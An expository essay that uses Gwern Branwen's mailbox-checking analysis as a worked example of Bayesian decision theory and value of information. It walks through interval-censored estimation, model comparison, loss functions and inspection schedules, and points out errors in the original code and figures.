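# Gwern Branwen's "When Should I Check the Mail?" as a worked example of the value of information

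## The mailbox problem and how information is priced

*When Should I Check The Mail?* is an essay in applied statistics by Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer who publishes long technical essays and self-experiments on his website, gwern.net. The site's *‘decision theory’ directory* dates it to 2015. The essay uses Bayesian decision theory to work out the best time of day to walk to a mailbox. In this method, a person assigns probabilities to whatever is unknown, revises them as observations come in, and takes the action with the lowest expected loss. The same method can be used to calculate the value of information, which is how much a person can expect an observation they haven't yet made to improve a decision, before subtracting the cost of making it.

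Branwen's mailbox stood more than 110 metres from his house, down a mostly unshaded driveway. The round trip took about ten minutes, in summer heat of up to 90°F (32°C), and he disliked making it only to find that his package had not come. He also did not want to watch the road all morning. So he walked out at varying times, mostly in the late morning, and wrote down the time and whether the mail was there. The essay's data include 77 such checks, from 20 June to 29 September 2015.

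Each time Branwen checked the mailbox, he learned only whether the mail had come. If he found mail at 11:00, it had come between midnight and 11:00, and if the box was empty, he assumed the mail would come between 11:00 and the next midnight. Statisticians call such records interval-censored data. They also occur in medicine, where a periodic checkup can reveal a cancer without showing when it began.

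A sensor on the mailbox would have given Branwen exact delivery times, and he looked into buying or building one. Most wireless mailbox alerts claimed a range of no more than about 30 metres, and he needed at least 200. A Raspberry Pi, a small computer, would have drained an ordinary battery within a day. A low-power logger built on an Arduino circuit board looked feasible, but he decided he did not care enough about the mail to learn the electronics. This was already a rough judgement about the value of information, because he was deciding that better data was not worth the effort of getting it.

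Branwen concluded from his records that the mail comes at about 11:00, that he should walk out to check at about 11:40, and that he could have stopped collecting data a good deal sooner than he did. The recommended time holds up well, but the published figures for the value of more data do not, and a good part of what readers can learn from the essay comes from the errors in those figures.

### Earlier examples, and a shortage of them

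Two posts on LessWrong, a group blog about reasoning, came before the essay, and both are listed at LessWrong's *Value of Information*. Vaniver, then a graduate student in operations research, published "Value of Information: Four Examples" on 22 November 2011. It opens with a bet in which a friend sticks gum to one face of a coin and offers $24 if the coin lands gum down, at $12 a play. Someone who has no idea how gum affects a coin, and so treats every possible bias as equally likely, expects to break even. Watching one trial flip before deciding whether to play is worth $2 to that person. Half the time the flip lands gum down, which raises the expected profit on the bet from zero to $4, and the other half of the time the person declines to play and loses nothing. Learning the coin's exact bias would be worth $3.

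Vaniver's most serious example was Kleinmuntz and Willis's work on protecting sites in California from terrorism. Experts estimated losses of up to $6 billion, yet a detailed study of a site was never worth more than $1.1 million. At some sites, the experts' quick estimates were enough to decide whether to spend money on protection, and a closer study would not have changed the decision. At borderline sites, a study might have changed it, but the two options were so close in value that choosing the wrong one would have cost little.

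Branwen's own "Value of Information: 8 examples" followed on 18 May 2012 and estimated the dollar value of experiments he had been running on himself. Melatonin, which he took for sleep, cost him about $10 a year, and never buying it again would have saved about $205 in present value at a 5% discount rate. He multiplied that saving by a 20% chance that melatonin did not work, reduced the result by a tenth because his experiment was imperfect, and valued the experiment at $36.80. At a minimum wage of $7 an hour, that justified about five hours of work, and he guessed that he had spent ten to fifteen. Vaniver corrected some of the post's figures in the comments. The mail essay is a more ambitious calculation of the same kind, using recorded data and a fitted statistical model instead of round guesses.

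Branwen finished the analysis enthusiastic about the method but unhappy with the literature. He had found plenty of discussion of Bayesian decision theory online but little application of it, and few worked examples in R, the statistical programming language he was using, to compare with his own code. The shortage matters because someone who writes an unfamiliar calculation with nothing to check it against can easily publish a wrong number without noticing.

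Teaching material is easier to find now. *Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Downey, 2026) provides free Python workshop notebooks on Bayesian comparisons of alternatives and on choosing well while still learning, though its outline does not mention calculating the value of information. *voi for Value of Information calculation* (Jackson, 2024) demonstrates an R package for that calculation on a small example model. There is almost no public trace of anyone using Branwen's essay, and LessWrong's list of posts on the value of information does not include it.

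### A delivery with two possible times

A small version of the mailbox problem is easy to solve by hand. Suppose the mail comes either at 11:00, with probability 0.8, or at 11:40, with probability 0.2. These probabilities are the prior, which is what the householder believes before seeing any evidence about the day.

The losses follow Branwen's and are measured in what he calls pseudo-minutes. He said he would wait at least an hour to save one round trip, so each walk to the mailbox counts as 60, and each minute that a delivered package sits in the box counts as 1. A householder who finds the box empty comes back at 13:00. Together, these rules form a loss function, which gives the loss from each action in each possible state of the world.

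| | Mail comes at 11:00 | Mail comes at 11:40 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check at 11:00 | 60 | 200 | 88 |
| Check at 11:40 | 100 | 60 | 92 |

The loss of 200 is two walks at 60 each plus the 80 minutes the package waits between 11:40 and 13:00. The loss of 100 is one walk plus a 40-minute wait. Weighted by the prior, the expected loss is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 200 = 88 for checking at 11:00 and 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 = 92 for checking at 11:40. No other time is worth considering. A walk at 11:20, for instance, still misses the late mail and adds 20 minutes of waiting when the mail is early. So the householder should go at 11:00, though it is only slightly better than 11:40.

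Now suppose the carrier telephones every morning with the exact delivery time. The householder walks out at that time and always loses 60, the loss from a single walk. The expected loss falls from 88 to 60. The difference of 28 is the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), which is the expected loss of the best decision now minus the expected loss if someone revealed the unknown before the decision. All of the 28 comes from the late days, one in five, when the call saves 140, an average of 28 a day. On the other days the call only confirms the householder's existing plan and saves nothing.

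Carriers do not usually telephone, but a neighbour might be able to predict "early" or "late" and be right 80% of the time in either case. She says "late" on 32% of days, made up of 16% when the mail is late and she is right, and 16% when it is early and she is wrong. After hearing "late", the householder should put the chance of late mail at 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5. This revised probability is called the posterior. With even odds, checking at 11:00 has an expected loss of 130 and checking at 11:40 has an expected loss of 80, so the householder waits until 11:40.

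On the other 68% of days she says "early". The chance of late mail then drops to 0.04 / 0.68, or about 0.06, and the walk at 11:00 has an expected loss of about 68.2. Averaged over both answers, the expected loss is 0.32 × 80 + 0.68 × 68.2, or about 72, compared with 88 without asking her. The difference of 16 is the expected value of sample information (EVSI), which is the reduction in loss from data not yet seen, averaged over the results it might give. If the trouble of asking her adds 5 pseudo-minutes to the loss, the net gain is 11 and the householder should ask.

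The neighbour's reports have value only if she is right more than 8/15 of the time, or about 53.3%. If p is the chance of late mail, checking at 11:00 has an expected loss of 60 + 140p and checking at 11:40 has an expected loss of 100 − 40p. The two are equal when p is 2/9, about 0.222, and waiting until 11:40 is better only when p is higher than that. If the neighbour is right 52% of the time and says "late", the chance of late mail rises from 0.2 to 0.104 / 0.488, about 0.213, which is not enough. If she says "early", the chance falls. The householder leaves at 11:00 either way, so her report has no value, even though it carries a little evidence. Above the 53.3% threshold, each further percentage point of accuracy adds 0.6 to the value of her reports.

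The value of a particular report is the difference in expected loss between the old action and the new one *under the same updated probabilities*. Suppose another neighbour is right 60% of the time, which makes her reports worth 4 by the formula. When she says "late", the chance of late mail becomes 0.273, and the best plan is to go at 11:40, with an expected loss of about 89. Under those probabilities, sticking to 11:00 would have an expected loss of about 98, so her report saves about 9 even though it is bad news. She says "late" on 44% of days, so the average saving is about 4. It is easy to compare the 89 with the 88 the householder expected before asking, but that mixes the value of the report with the luck of what it revealed.

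In symbols, let L(a, t) be the loss from checking at time a when the mail comes at time t, let x be the report, and let E stand for an average weighted by probability:

```
EVPI = min_a E[L(a, t)]  −  E_t[ min_a L(a, t) ]
EVSI = min_a E[L(a, t)]  −  E_x[ min_a E[L(a, t) | x] ]
```

Both formulas begin with the loss from the best action available now. In the second term of each, the choice of action a is inside the average because the householder chooses after learning something.

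### When free information can hurt

For an ideal Bayesian with one decision to make, EVSI is never negative and never exceeds EVPI. EVSI is never negative because the householder can ignore the neighbour's report. Going at 11:00 has an average loss of 88 with or without the report, so choosing the better time after each answer cannot have a higher average loss. EVSI never exceeds EVPI because, for any delivery time, the best walk for that time has no greater loss than the walk a report might prompt. In the example, EVSI is 16 and EVPI is 28.

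These bounds make it easy to check a calculation. An EVSI well below zero or well above the EVPI points to a mistake in the calculation or a broken assumption, although an estimate from random simulation can fall slightly outside either limit by chance. The two figures have to cover the same decisions, because imperfect information that helps on a hundred mornings may well be worth more than perfect information about one.

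The statistician I. J. Good proved the lower bound in a well-known theorem published in 1967. He worked within Leonard Savage's decision theory, in which a rational agent maximises expected utility, and showed that such an agent never does better, in expectation, by turning down free evidence. Looking is strictly preferable if there is any chance that the evidence will change the decision for the better. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to two forerunners, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a neglected 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

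The theorem applies only when the evidence is free, and Branwen's was not, since every observation required a walk in the heat. His data could therefore have a positive value and still not be worth collecting. Gathering the evidence must also not affect the outcome, so the theorem no longer applies if the carrier notices someone timing her and changes her round. The theorem also doesn't automatically extend to agents who follow some rule other than maximising expected utility. Pettigrew (2024) discusses such agents in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, a book-length treatment of the theorem.

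The condition most likely to fail in practice is that the agent must revise probabilities correctly. Suppose the householder believes that the neighbour is right 80% of the time when the true figure is 52%. The householder will then follow her advice every day, and the average loss will be 88.8 instead of 88. The difference is less than a minute of waiting, but the householder would have done better not to ask, even though the report was free. Someone who fits the wrong statistical model to a mail carrier's delivery times can end up worse off in the same way.

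## Estimating the delivery time from yes-or-no checks

Branwen wrote times as minutes after midnight, so 11:00 is 660. If he found mail at 11:00, he recorded that day's delivery time as the interval from 0 to 660, and if the box was empty, he recorded it as the interval from 660 to 1440. Every interval in his data is more than ten hours long, but 77 of them were enough to estimate the carrier's average delivery time to within about nine minutes.

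*Nonparametric Estimation in Uniform Deconvolution and Interval Censoring* (2025) calls data with a single inspection per event "current status" data, or interval censoring case 1.

To estimate the delivery time from these intervals, Branwen assumed that delivery times follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean and standard deviation. His prior for the mean was also normal, centred on 10:50 (650 minutes after midnight) with a standard deviation of 30 minutes. For the standard deviation of delivery times, he treated every value from 10 to 60 minutes as equally likely. He reasoned that he would never have noticed much variation if it were below 10 minutes, and that the mail would sometimes come at 8:00 if it were above an hour.

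Let μ be the mean, σ the spread and Φ(z) the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For a check at time c, the model gives:

```
P(mail is there at c)  =  Φ((c − μ) / σ)
P(box is empty at c)   =  1 − Φ((c − μ) / σ)
```

The posterior for the mean and the spread is the prior multiplied by the probability of each day's result, then rescaled to total 1.

### Why the mean is easier to find than the spread

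Suppose the spread is 27 minutes and the mean is 10:40, 11:00 or 11:20. An empty box at 11:00 has a probability of 0.77 if the mean is 11:20 and 0.23 if it is 10:40, so it favours the later mean by about 3.4 to 1. Finding mail at 11:00 the next day favours the earlier mean by the same factor, so the two results cancel. But a mean of 11:00 would produce a mixture of results. After ten checks at 11:00, five with mail and five without, the data favour 11:00 over either alternative by between five and six to one.

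While every check has had the same result, the mean delivery time could lie almost anywhere on one side of the check times. One opposite result rules out most of that range. Branwen saw this when he added simulated checks one at a time. Even with a prior that allowed any minute of the day, the estimate settled close to the true mean within four or five checks, which surprised him.

If 11:00 is the mean delivery time, however, ten checks at 11:00 provide no information about the spread, because half of them should find mail whether the spread is 15 minutes or 50. A check at 11:30 is more useful because it should find mail 98% of the time with a spread of 15 minutes but only 73% of the time with a spread of 50. Branwen made 60 of his 77 checks within half an hour of the estimated mean. He found the box empty on all nine checks before that window and found mail on all eight after it. These results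 are evidence against a very large spread, but they don't determine its size.

Branwen asked when he should check the mail to learn about the spread of delivery times, but could not find an answer. Under the normal model, the answer comes from Fisher information, a standard measure of how much an observation can reveal about an unknown number. The best checks for estimating the spread are about 1.6 standard deviations from the mean, which is about 43 minutes before or after the average delivery if the standard deviation is 27 minutes. Each of these checks gives only about 30% as much information about the spread as an exact delivery time would. A check made exactly at the mean gives no information about the spread, but it gives 2/π, or about 64%, as much information about the mean as an exact time.

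For the full calculation, Branwen used JAGS, a program that draws thousands of possible values from the posterior. He first tried it on 30 simulated checks with a true mean of 650 and a true spread of 30. JAGS estimated a mean of 665 and a spread of 40, with a 95% interval for the spread of 19 to 59 minutes. The prior range for the spread was 10 to 60 minutes, so the 30 checks barely narrowed it.

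The 77 real checks gave a mean delivery time of 10:58, with a 95% interval from 10:49 to 11:07. The estimated spread was 27 minutes, but values from 16 to 48 minutes were also plausible.

Someone deciding when to check the mail needs the predictive distribution, which gives the probabilities of the next delivery time. It combines day-to-day variation with uncertainty about the carrier's habits. Based on the checks alone, the central 95% of this distribution ran from 10:02 to 11:53, or 111 minutes. Nearly all of that width came from the spread of delivery times around the mean. Knowing the mean exactly would have narrowed the window by only 1% to 2%.

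### Five days without a regular delivery

Five of the 77 checks should probably not be in the data because they fell on Sundays (21 June, 5 July and 23 August 2015) or holidays (Independence Day on 4 July and Labor Day on 7 September). Branwen found the box empty each time, and his code treats each result as a sign that the mail came later that day.

Notices from 2015 confirm that regular mail delivery stopped on the holidays. USPS announced in *Western NY Postal Schedule for 4th of July* (2015) that it would deliver only Priority Express Mail to homes on Saturday 4 July. OPM's *2015 Federal Holidays* lists Labor Day on 7 September, and Big Island Now's *Labor Day 2015* (2015) lists mail delivery among that day's closures. Most federal employees had Friday 3 July off, but the Postal Service delivered as normal, so Branwen's empty box at 10:27 that morning is a valid observation.

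The one exception on Sundays was Amazon parcels, which the Postal Service agreed in October 2013 to deliver on that day, according to USPS OIG's *Sunday Parcel Delivery Service*. By September 2015, the service covered more than 1,200 sites, MPR News reported in *Sunday Amazon deliveries land in Minnesota* (2015). Some places could therefore get parcels on Sundays, but a Sunday delivery would have been little help in estimating when the regular carrier came on weekdays, because software planned the Sunday routes across several ZIP codes according to that day's parcels.

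All five mistaken records push the estimated mean later. Branwen found mail on 40 of 77 checks (52%), or 40 of 72 (56%) without those five days. By a rough calculation, the mistakes shift the mean by about three minutes in the model that uses only the checks, and by about two in the model that also includes exact delivery times. Both shifts are smaller than the uncertainty in the mean, though more Sunday checks would have made them larger.

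### Exact times and a change of carrier

Partway through, Branwen realised he had some exact delivery times. Package-tracking emails gave the minute of delivery, though they arrived too late in the day to help him decide when to walk. He had also sometimes seen the carrier on her round. He had 28 exact times in total, five from 2010 to 2014 and 23 from 2015.

The five earlier deliveries averaged 11:43 and the 23 later ones averaged just after 11:00. A rank test, which compares the order of the times and doesn't assume a bell curve, estimated the difference at 41 minutes, with a 95% interval from 19 to 67. Branwen remembered that an older man used to bring the mail and that a younger woman now did. She might have driven faster, or the route might have changed at the same time. Some shift seems likely, although there were only five earlier deliveries and one was in mid-December, when the mail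 often runs late.

He then fitted a multilevel model in which each carrier has a separate mean and spread, but the two means are tied to a common average. This lets him use the old deliveries to help estimate the current carrier's times without treating the two carriers as the same person. To include the yes-or-no checks, he entered each exact time as an interval half a minute long and dropped the check for any day that already had an exact time. That left 57 checks and 28 exact times.

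| Data used for 2015 | Mean | Spread (minutes) | 95% prediction window | Width (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 checks | 10:58 | 27 | 10:02–11:53 | 111 |
| 23 exact times | 11:01 | 21 | 10:17–11:44 | 87 |
| 57 checks and 23 exact times | 11:03 | 21 | 10:20–11:46 | 86 |

The prediction window narrowed by about 25 minutes, or 23%. The text of *When Should I Check The Mail?* gives the reduction as almost 30%, partly because it gives the upper end of the final window as 702 minutes, while its table lists 705.7.

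The exact times produced nearly all of this improvement. Adding 57 checks to them narrowed the window by less than two minutes, although it did shrink the 95% interval for the mean from 18 minutes to 12. Branwen concluded that anyone who wants precise predictions should keep the intervals short.

The exact times may slightly understate how much the carrier's arrival time varies. On nine of the 20 days with both a check and an exact time, the two were within five minutes of each other, presumably because Branwen was outside and saw her. He could see her only if she came while he was out or watching the road, so deliveries close to his usual walking time are more likely to be in the sample, and the true spread could be somewhat more than 21 minutes.

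### Estimating by simulation

Branwen also tried approximate Bayesian computation, a method for problems where it is easy to simulate a process but hard to write down the probability of the data. In its simplest form:

1. Draw a possible mean and spread from the prior.
2. Use them to simulate a full set of deliveries and checks.
3. Keep the pair if the simulated data match the real data, and otherwise throw it away.
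4. Repeat many times. The pairs that survive are a sample from the posterior.

Requiring simulated data to match the real data exactly soon becomes impractical. *Fundamentals and Recent Developments in Approximate Bayesian Computation* explains that the chance of an exact match is often negligible, so practitioners accept any simulated data within a set distance of the real data and get an approximate posterior. Branwen ran into this problem with only four checks, when the program needed millions of attempts and took hours to run.

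Branwen tried two looser rules. The first kept a pair if the average start and average end of the simulated intervals were each within a minute of the real averages, and it gave a mean of 648 and a spread of 27. The second kept a pair if the simulated checks found mail exactly 40 times, as the real ones had, and it gave a mean of 650 and a spread of 35. He judged the second rule "perhaps not as good" because its spread was further from the JAGS estimate.

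In fact, matching the count had added almost nothing to the prior. For these runs Branwen had given the mean a prior centred on 650 with a standard deviation of 20, and had again treated all spreads from 10 to 60 as equally likely. The surviving pairs have nearly the same quartiles:

| | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, prior | 636.5 | 650.0 | 663.5 |
| Mean, surviving pairs | 636.6 | 650.0 | 663.8 |
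| Spread, prior | 22.5 | 35.0 | 47.5 |
| Spread, surviving pairs | 22.7 | 35.0 | 47.6 |

The cause is a line in the simulation that draws the check times from the same bell curve as the delivery times. The simulated Branwen checks at around the guessed mean, whether that is 10:30 or 11:30, so he finds mail about half the time. Every guess therefore has roughly the same chance of producing 40 successes, about one in twelve, and the rule rejects good and bad guesses at about the same rate.

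The same line undermines the run that matched the averages. In that run, a guess could be accepted only if the simulated walks fell at suitable times, so the estimate depended heavily on when Branwen went to the mailbox. His real walks averaged 11:01, close to the average delivery, which made the answer look reasonable. Keeping the 77 real check times and simulating only the deliveries would fix this. Even then, the number of successes would help to estimate the mean but be of little use for estimating the spread.

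A standard way of testing Bayesian software could have missed this failure. Simulation-based calibration checking draws parameters from the prior, simulates data from them, and tests whether the posteriors cover the true values as often as they should. A method that ignores the data and returns the prior can pass, because the true values came from the prior too. In *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) showed that previously reported versions could never detect a posterior equal to the prior, and added test quantities that depend on the data. For a problem as small as the mailbox, printing the prior next to the result is enough to catch the failure.

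### Comparing four distributions

Branwen was more worried about assuming a normal distribution than about his priors. He quoted the statistician Andrew Gelman's point that the prior enters a calculation like this once, while the assumed distribution of the data enters it again with every observation. It is also easy to invent a reason for almost any distribution. If each stop adds a small random delay, delivery times should be roughly normal, but if delays multiply, delivery times should be log-normal, with a longer tail of late deliveries. Occasional very early or late deliveries would favour Student's t-distribution, which resembles the normal but has fatter tails.

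Branwen first tested the fitted two-carrier model by simulating new data from it and counting how often the checks found mail. The real count of 40 fell near the middle of the simulated counts. This is weak support for a bell curve, because almost any distribution with its middle near 11:00 would pass.

He then compared the normal, t, log-normal and exponential distributions. JAGS couldn't supply the usual deviance-based scores for interval-censored data, so Branwen used leave-one-out cross-validation, which removes one record, fits the model to the rest, and tests whether it can predict the missing record. In this case, the prediction was whether mail would be in the box at the time of the check. *A Note on Bayesian Modeling Specification of Censored Data in JAGS* (Qi, Zhou and Plummer, 2020) later identified an error in how JAGS's built-in censoring function computes the deviance, and proposed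 another way to write models with censored data.

The scores were 0.632 for the normal, 0.634 for the t, 0.499 for the log-normal and 0.450 for the exponential. Branwen compared them with the 0.5 he expected from guessing. He concluded that the normal and the t were about equally good and that the other two could be rejected.

Several faults in this comparison are visible in the published listing, although only rerunning a corrected version would show how much each one matters:

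- The routine creates a dataset with one record removed, but then passes the *full* dataset to the model. One record in 85 has little influence, so the scores may not change much, but the test is not leave-one-out.
- It scores all 28 exact delivery times as though Branwen had found an empty box. With those included, the right answer is "not there" for 59 of the 85 records. Someone who always answered "no" would score 0.69 and beat all four models.
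- The t model uses a t-distribution to fit the data but draws its *predictions* from a normal. Its fatter tails never reach the scores, so a near-tie with the normal is only to be expected.
- The log-normal model uses the logarithm of the spread in minutes as the spread on the logarithmic scale. That gives values from 2.3 to 4.1, when about 0.04 would match the data.

The log-normal's spread is far too wide. With a median delivery of 10:50 and a logarithmic spread of 2.3, about a third of deliveries would come either before 01:05 or more than four days later. With the right spread, a log-normal would be hard to tell from a normal on these data, and Branwen's test gives no reason to reject it. The exponential should be rejected, because its spread always equals its mean, so a carrier who came at 11:00 on average would have a spread of 11 hours.

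Branwen's final comparison used approximate Bayesian computation to count how often each model's simulated data resembled the real checks. Of 20,000 accepted simulations, 10,096 came from the t model, 9,904 from the normal, and none from the other two. This comparison reuses the same predictions, including the normal predictions labeled as the t model's and the very widely scattered log-normal ones, so it isn't independent confirmation.

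These faults do not affect the earlier estimates of the carrier's habits. The 23 exact times from 2015 have a mean just after 11:00 and a standard deviation of 20 minutes, and calculating these does not require the faulty code. It remains unknown how often the mail comes very early or very late, and 23 exact times are too few to settle that, even with a perfect comparison.

In the conclusions to *When Should I Check The Mail?*, Branwen warned that in JAGS it is easy to lose track of a model's structure "and write the wrong thing", and that long running times make it harder to get a program right. He also wrote that checks of a model's fit, like software tests, "can only show the presence of bugs & not their absence".

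Branwen found the normal and t models equally good, so he mixed their predictions in equal parts and used the mixture to choose a walking time. Both halves of the mixture are normal distributions, including the one for the t model, and both use all 85 records without distinguishing between the two carriers. The five deliveries from 2010 to 2014 therefore make the predicted times later and more spread out, even though Branwen had already built a model that separated the carriers.

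## Choosing when to walk to the mailbox

Branwen had a set of predicted delivery times and had to choose one time to walk to the mailbox. Using squared error, the usual default in statistics, would have meant going at the average predicted time. Squared error counts going five minutes early as just as bad as going five minutes late, but going late only leaves the package waiting for five minutes, while going early means he has to make the trip again. It also counts a ten-minute delay as four times as bad as a five-minute one, and to Branwen it seemed only twice as bad.

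He therefore wrote his own loss function. With t for the time of the walk and d for the time of delivery, both in minutes after midnight, the loss in pseudo-minutes is:

```
Mail is there:   60 + (t − d)
Box is empty:    120 + (780 − d)
```

The 780 is his return at 13:00. If the mail comes at 11:00, a walk at 11:05 has a loss of 65 and a walk at 10:55 has a loss of 240. (One of the illustrations in *When Should I Check The Mail?* gives 70 for a walk at 11:20 after an 11:00 delivery, but the rule makes it 80.)

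For each minute of the day, Branwen averaged the loss from checking the mail at that time over his predicted deliveries, then chose the minute with the lowest average. The best time was about 11:40, with an expected loss of 108.5. Going ten minutes later added only 1.7. His program printed 11:41 because R numbers list entries from 1 and this list began at minute 0, but his prose gives the right time.

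### The best time by hand

The same problem can be solved on paper if deliveries follow a normal distribution with a mean of 11:00 and a spread of 25 minutes, which is close to what Branwen estimated. Someone who always goes too early has an average loss of 120 + (780 − 660) = 240. Finding the mail at time t instead saves the second walk, worth 60, and the wait from t until 13:00, for a total saving of 840 − t. If F(t) is the probability that the mail has come by t, the expected loss is:

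```
L(t)  =  240 − F(t) × (840 − t)
```

Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition for the best time, where f(t) is the density of deliveries at t, or roughly the probability that the mail comes in the next minute:

```
F(t)  =  f(t) × (840 − t)
```

The left side is the average loss from delaying the walk by a minute, since a package that has already arrived waits a minute longer. The right side is the average benefit, which is the chance that the mail comes during that minute multiplied by the loss avoided by not missing it. At 11:00, waiting another minute adds an average loss of 0.5 but avoids one of about 2.9, so it is much too early to leave. The two sides are equal at about 11:34, when each is 0.91.

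| Time of walk | Chance that the mail is there | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10:30 | 12% | 216 |
| 11:00 | 50% | 150 |
| 11:20 | 79% | 114 |
| 11:34 | 91% | 107 |
| 11:40 | 95% | 108 |
| 11:50 | 98% | 113 |
| 12:00 | 99% | 121 |

Minimizing squared error would have led Branwen to walk at 11:00 and lose an extra 43 pseudo-minutes per package. The exact minute hardly matters near the best time, because any walk between 11:27 and 11:42 has an expected loss within 2 pseudo-minutes of the minimum.

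The best time also depends little on the value of 60 for a walk. Halving that value moves the best time to 11:31, and doubling it moves the best time to 11:39. Most of the penalty for a miss at 11:34 comes from the long wait until 13:00.

Branwen's answer was later than 11:34 partly because his mixture included the earlier carrier's late deliveries. With only the estimates for the current carrier (a mean of about 11:03 and a spread of 21 minutes), the condition again gives 11:34. Under those estimates, checking at 11:40, as he recommended, loses between one and two pseudo-minutes more than checking at the best time.

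### A different loss in the code

The loss function in the published code differs slightly from the one in the prose. When the box is empty, the code adds 780 − t where the prose has 780 − d, so it counts the wait from the time of the failed walk, even though the package had not yet arrived.

For very early walks the difference is large. If Branwen walks out at 08:00 and the mail comes at 11:00, the loss is 240 by the prose and 420 by the code. Near the best time it is small, because misses are rare and the mail usually arrives soon after them. The code's version changes the condition to:

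```
2F(t) − 1  =  f(t) × (840 − t)
```

The mismatch between the code and the prose rule is an error, but it barely changes the recommended time. In the hand-worked example, the best time moves from 11:34 to 11:35. Someone who followed the code's answer would lose less than a tenth of a pseudo-minute under the prose rule.

### Coming back before 13:00

The return at 13:00 is a more doubtful part of the loss function. Branwen knew that a full solution would update the probabilities after he found the box empty and work out the next best time to look. He called that "impracticable for daily usage" and said he would actually give up in frustration until about 13:00.

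Branwen could have worked out the whole schedule in advance instead of recalculating each day, because he would make another walk only if he had found the box empty.

In the hand-worked example, the box is empty at 11:34 on about one day in twelve. On those days the mail comes at about 11:46 on average, and the package then sits in the box for well over an hour. If he can go back whenever he likes, at 60 pseudo-minutes a walk, the best plan is to go at about 11:25, again at 11:53 if the box was empty, and again at 12:14 if it was still empty. He would need the third walk for fewer than 2% of packages. The expected loss per package falls from 106.7 to about 100.5.

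The first walk is nine minutes earlier because a miss now matters less. He makes 1.18 walks per package on average instead of 1.09, but the average wait falls from about 42 minutes to 30.

This is an old problem in industrial engineering, where a machine may have failed without anyone noticing. Each inspection has a cost, and so does each minute between the failure and its discovery. Barlow, Hunter and Proschan published the classical treatment, "Optimum Checking Procedures", in 1963, and Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, called its solution "the most famous". For the mailbox, delivery takes the place of failure, and the gap between one walk and the next is:

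```
x(k+1) − x(k)  =  [F(x(k)) − F(x(k−1))] / f(x(k))  −  60
```

Here x(k) is the time of walk number k, and F(x(0)) is zero. The method is to guess the time of the first walk and calculate the rest from it. If a gap between walks is longer than the one before, the first walk was too late, and if a gap is negative, it was too early. In the mailbox example, 11:25:00 is too early and 11:25:18 is too late, so the right time for the first walk is between them.

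A good schedule doesn't require that much precision. Kaio and Osaki compared the exact method with three simpler approximations for one kind of machine. The exact schedule cost 95.1 and the approximations cost between 95.1 and 95.5, so they recommended using whichever method was convenient. Branwen could likewise have kept his 13:00 walk and gone at 11:26 and 11:57 first, stopping as soon as the mail was there. That schedule has an expected loss of about 101 and achieves most of the saving.

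That improvement is more than three times the 1.7 Branwen calculated for going at 11:40 instead of 11:50. It depends on a second walk being no more unpleasant than the first, and his mention of "frustration & disgust" suggests that it might have been worse. If so, the loss function should have given the second walk a larger penalty.

### Checking to learn

The best time to collect a package generally differs from the best time to learn about the carrier. Branwen looked for the best time to learn with a separate calculation based on entropy, which measures how uncertain a distribution is. The entropy of a normal distribution depends only on its spread, and reducing the entropy by 0.01 narrows the spread by about 1%.

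For each minute from 10:00 to 12:08, Branwen's program drew a possible delivery time and recorded whether a check at that minute would have found mail. It then added the result to the data, refitted the models and measured how far the entropy had fallen. It did this ten times for each minute and averaged the decreases to estimate the expected information gain. The highest estimate was 0.0116, at 10:52.

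That time is hard to trust because ten simulations are far too few when each depends on a short run of JAGS. By a rough calculation, random error in the fits gives each ten-run average a typical error of at least 0.006, while adding one more check to the existing 77 should reduce the entropy by about 0.005 at most. With 129 candidate times, the one chosen may have come out best only because of random error. These estimates are hard to make even with more computing time. The review *Optimal experimental design* (2024) explains that the standard nested simulations for information gain are biased and converge more slowly than ordinary ones.

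The listing also measures the gain against the wrong baseline. It computes the old entropy from the combined data, including the exact delivery times, but adds each simulated check to the 77 yes-or-no records alone. As a result, 0.0116 is not the gain from one more check, though the error shifts every candidate's gain by the same amount and so doesn't change which time has the largest gain.

The winning time is also implausible because it is only six minutes before the estimated mean. Checking about 43 minutes from the mean, the best distance for learning the spread, should reduce the entropy several times as much.

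Branwen followed the program's advice for six checks in late September, at about 12:00, 10:00, 12:08, 10:59, 10:57 and 10:52. The published search only considers times from 10:00 to 12:08, so the program might have chosen an earlier second check or a later third one if the range had been wider. Some jumping between early and late times is reasonable, because checks on either side of the mean provide about the same amount of information about the spread. The later move to the middle of the range is harder to explain, and noise in the search could easily have produced it.

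Research on sensitivity testing is a better guide to when to make yes-or-no checks. It deals with problems such as finding the height from which a dropped explosive will detonate. *Gonogo* (Roediger, 2020) documents software for such tests. Under the normal model, the best way to learn both the mean and the spread is to split the tests between two points, 1.138 standard deviations above and below the mean.

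In the hand-worked example, those points, which make up the ideal learning schedule, are 10:32 and 11:28. On a day when a package is due, the later check has an expected loss of 108, almost the same as the best possible walk. The earlier check has an expected loss of 213, about twice as much. On a day with no package due, the only loss from either check is the walk itself.

Learning about the carrier's habits is useful to Branwen only if it leads to better-timed walks. *Active Inference with People* (2026) quotes the statistician Dennis Lindley, who wrote in 1956 that information gain suits an experiment whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". Go, Qian and Yoon (2026), in *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty*, found that the choice between these two goals matters in simulated problems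 such as managing an epidemic and controlling drug doses. When they judged experiments by the resulting decisions, a much wider range of designs was nearly optimal than when they used information gain.

*Action-BED* (2026) defines the best data to collect as the data that leads to the lowest expected loss when the person acts on it as well as possible. This definition is more suitable for a decision like Branwen's, and it amounts to choosing the data with the highest expected value of sample information (EVSI).

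### Thompson sampling

Branwen also wrote a program that collects and learns at the same time, using a method called Thompson sampling. Each day it goes through these steps:

1. Draw one plausible mean and spread for the carrier from the posterior.
2. Find the best time to walk if those were the true values.
3. Walk out at that time.
4. Add the result to the data and update the posterior.

While the carrier's habits are uncertain, the draws vary from day to day, and so do the times of the walks. This variation serves as experimentation, so nobody has to decide separately when to experiment. As data accumulate, the draws become more alike and the walks settle near the best time.

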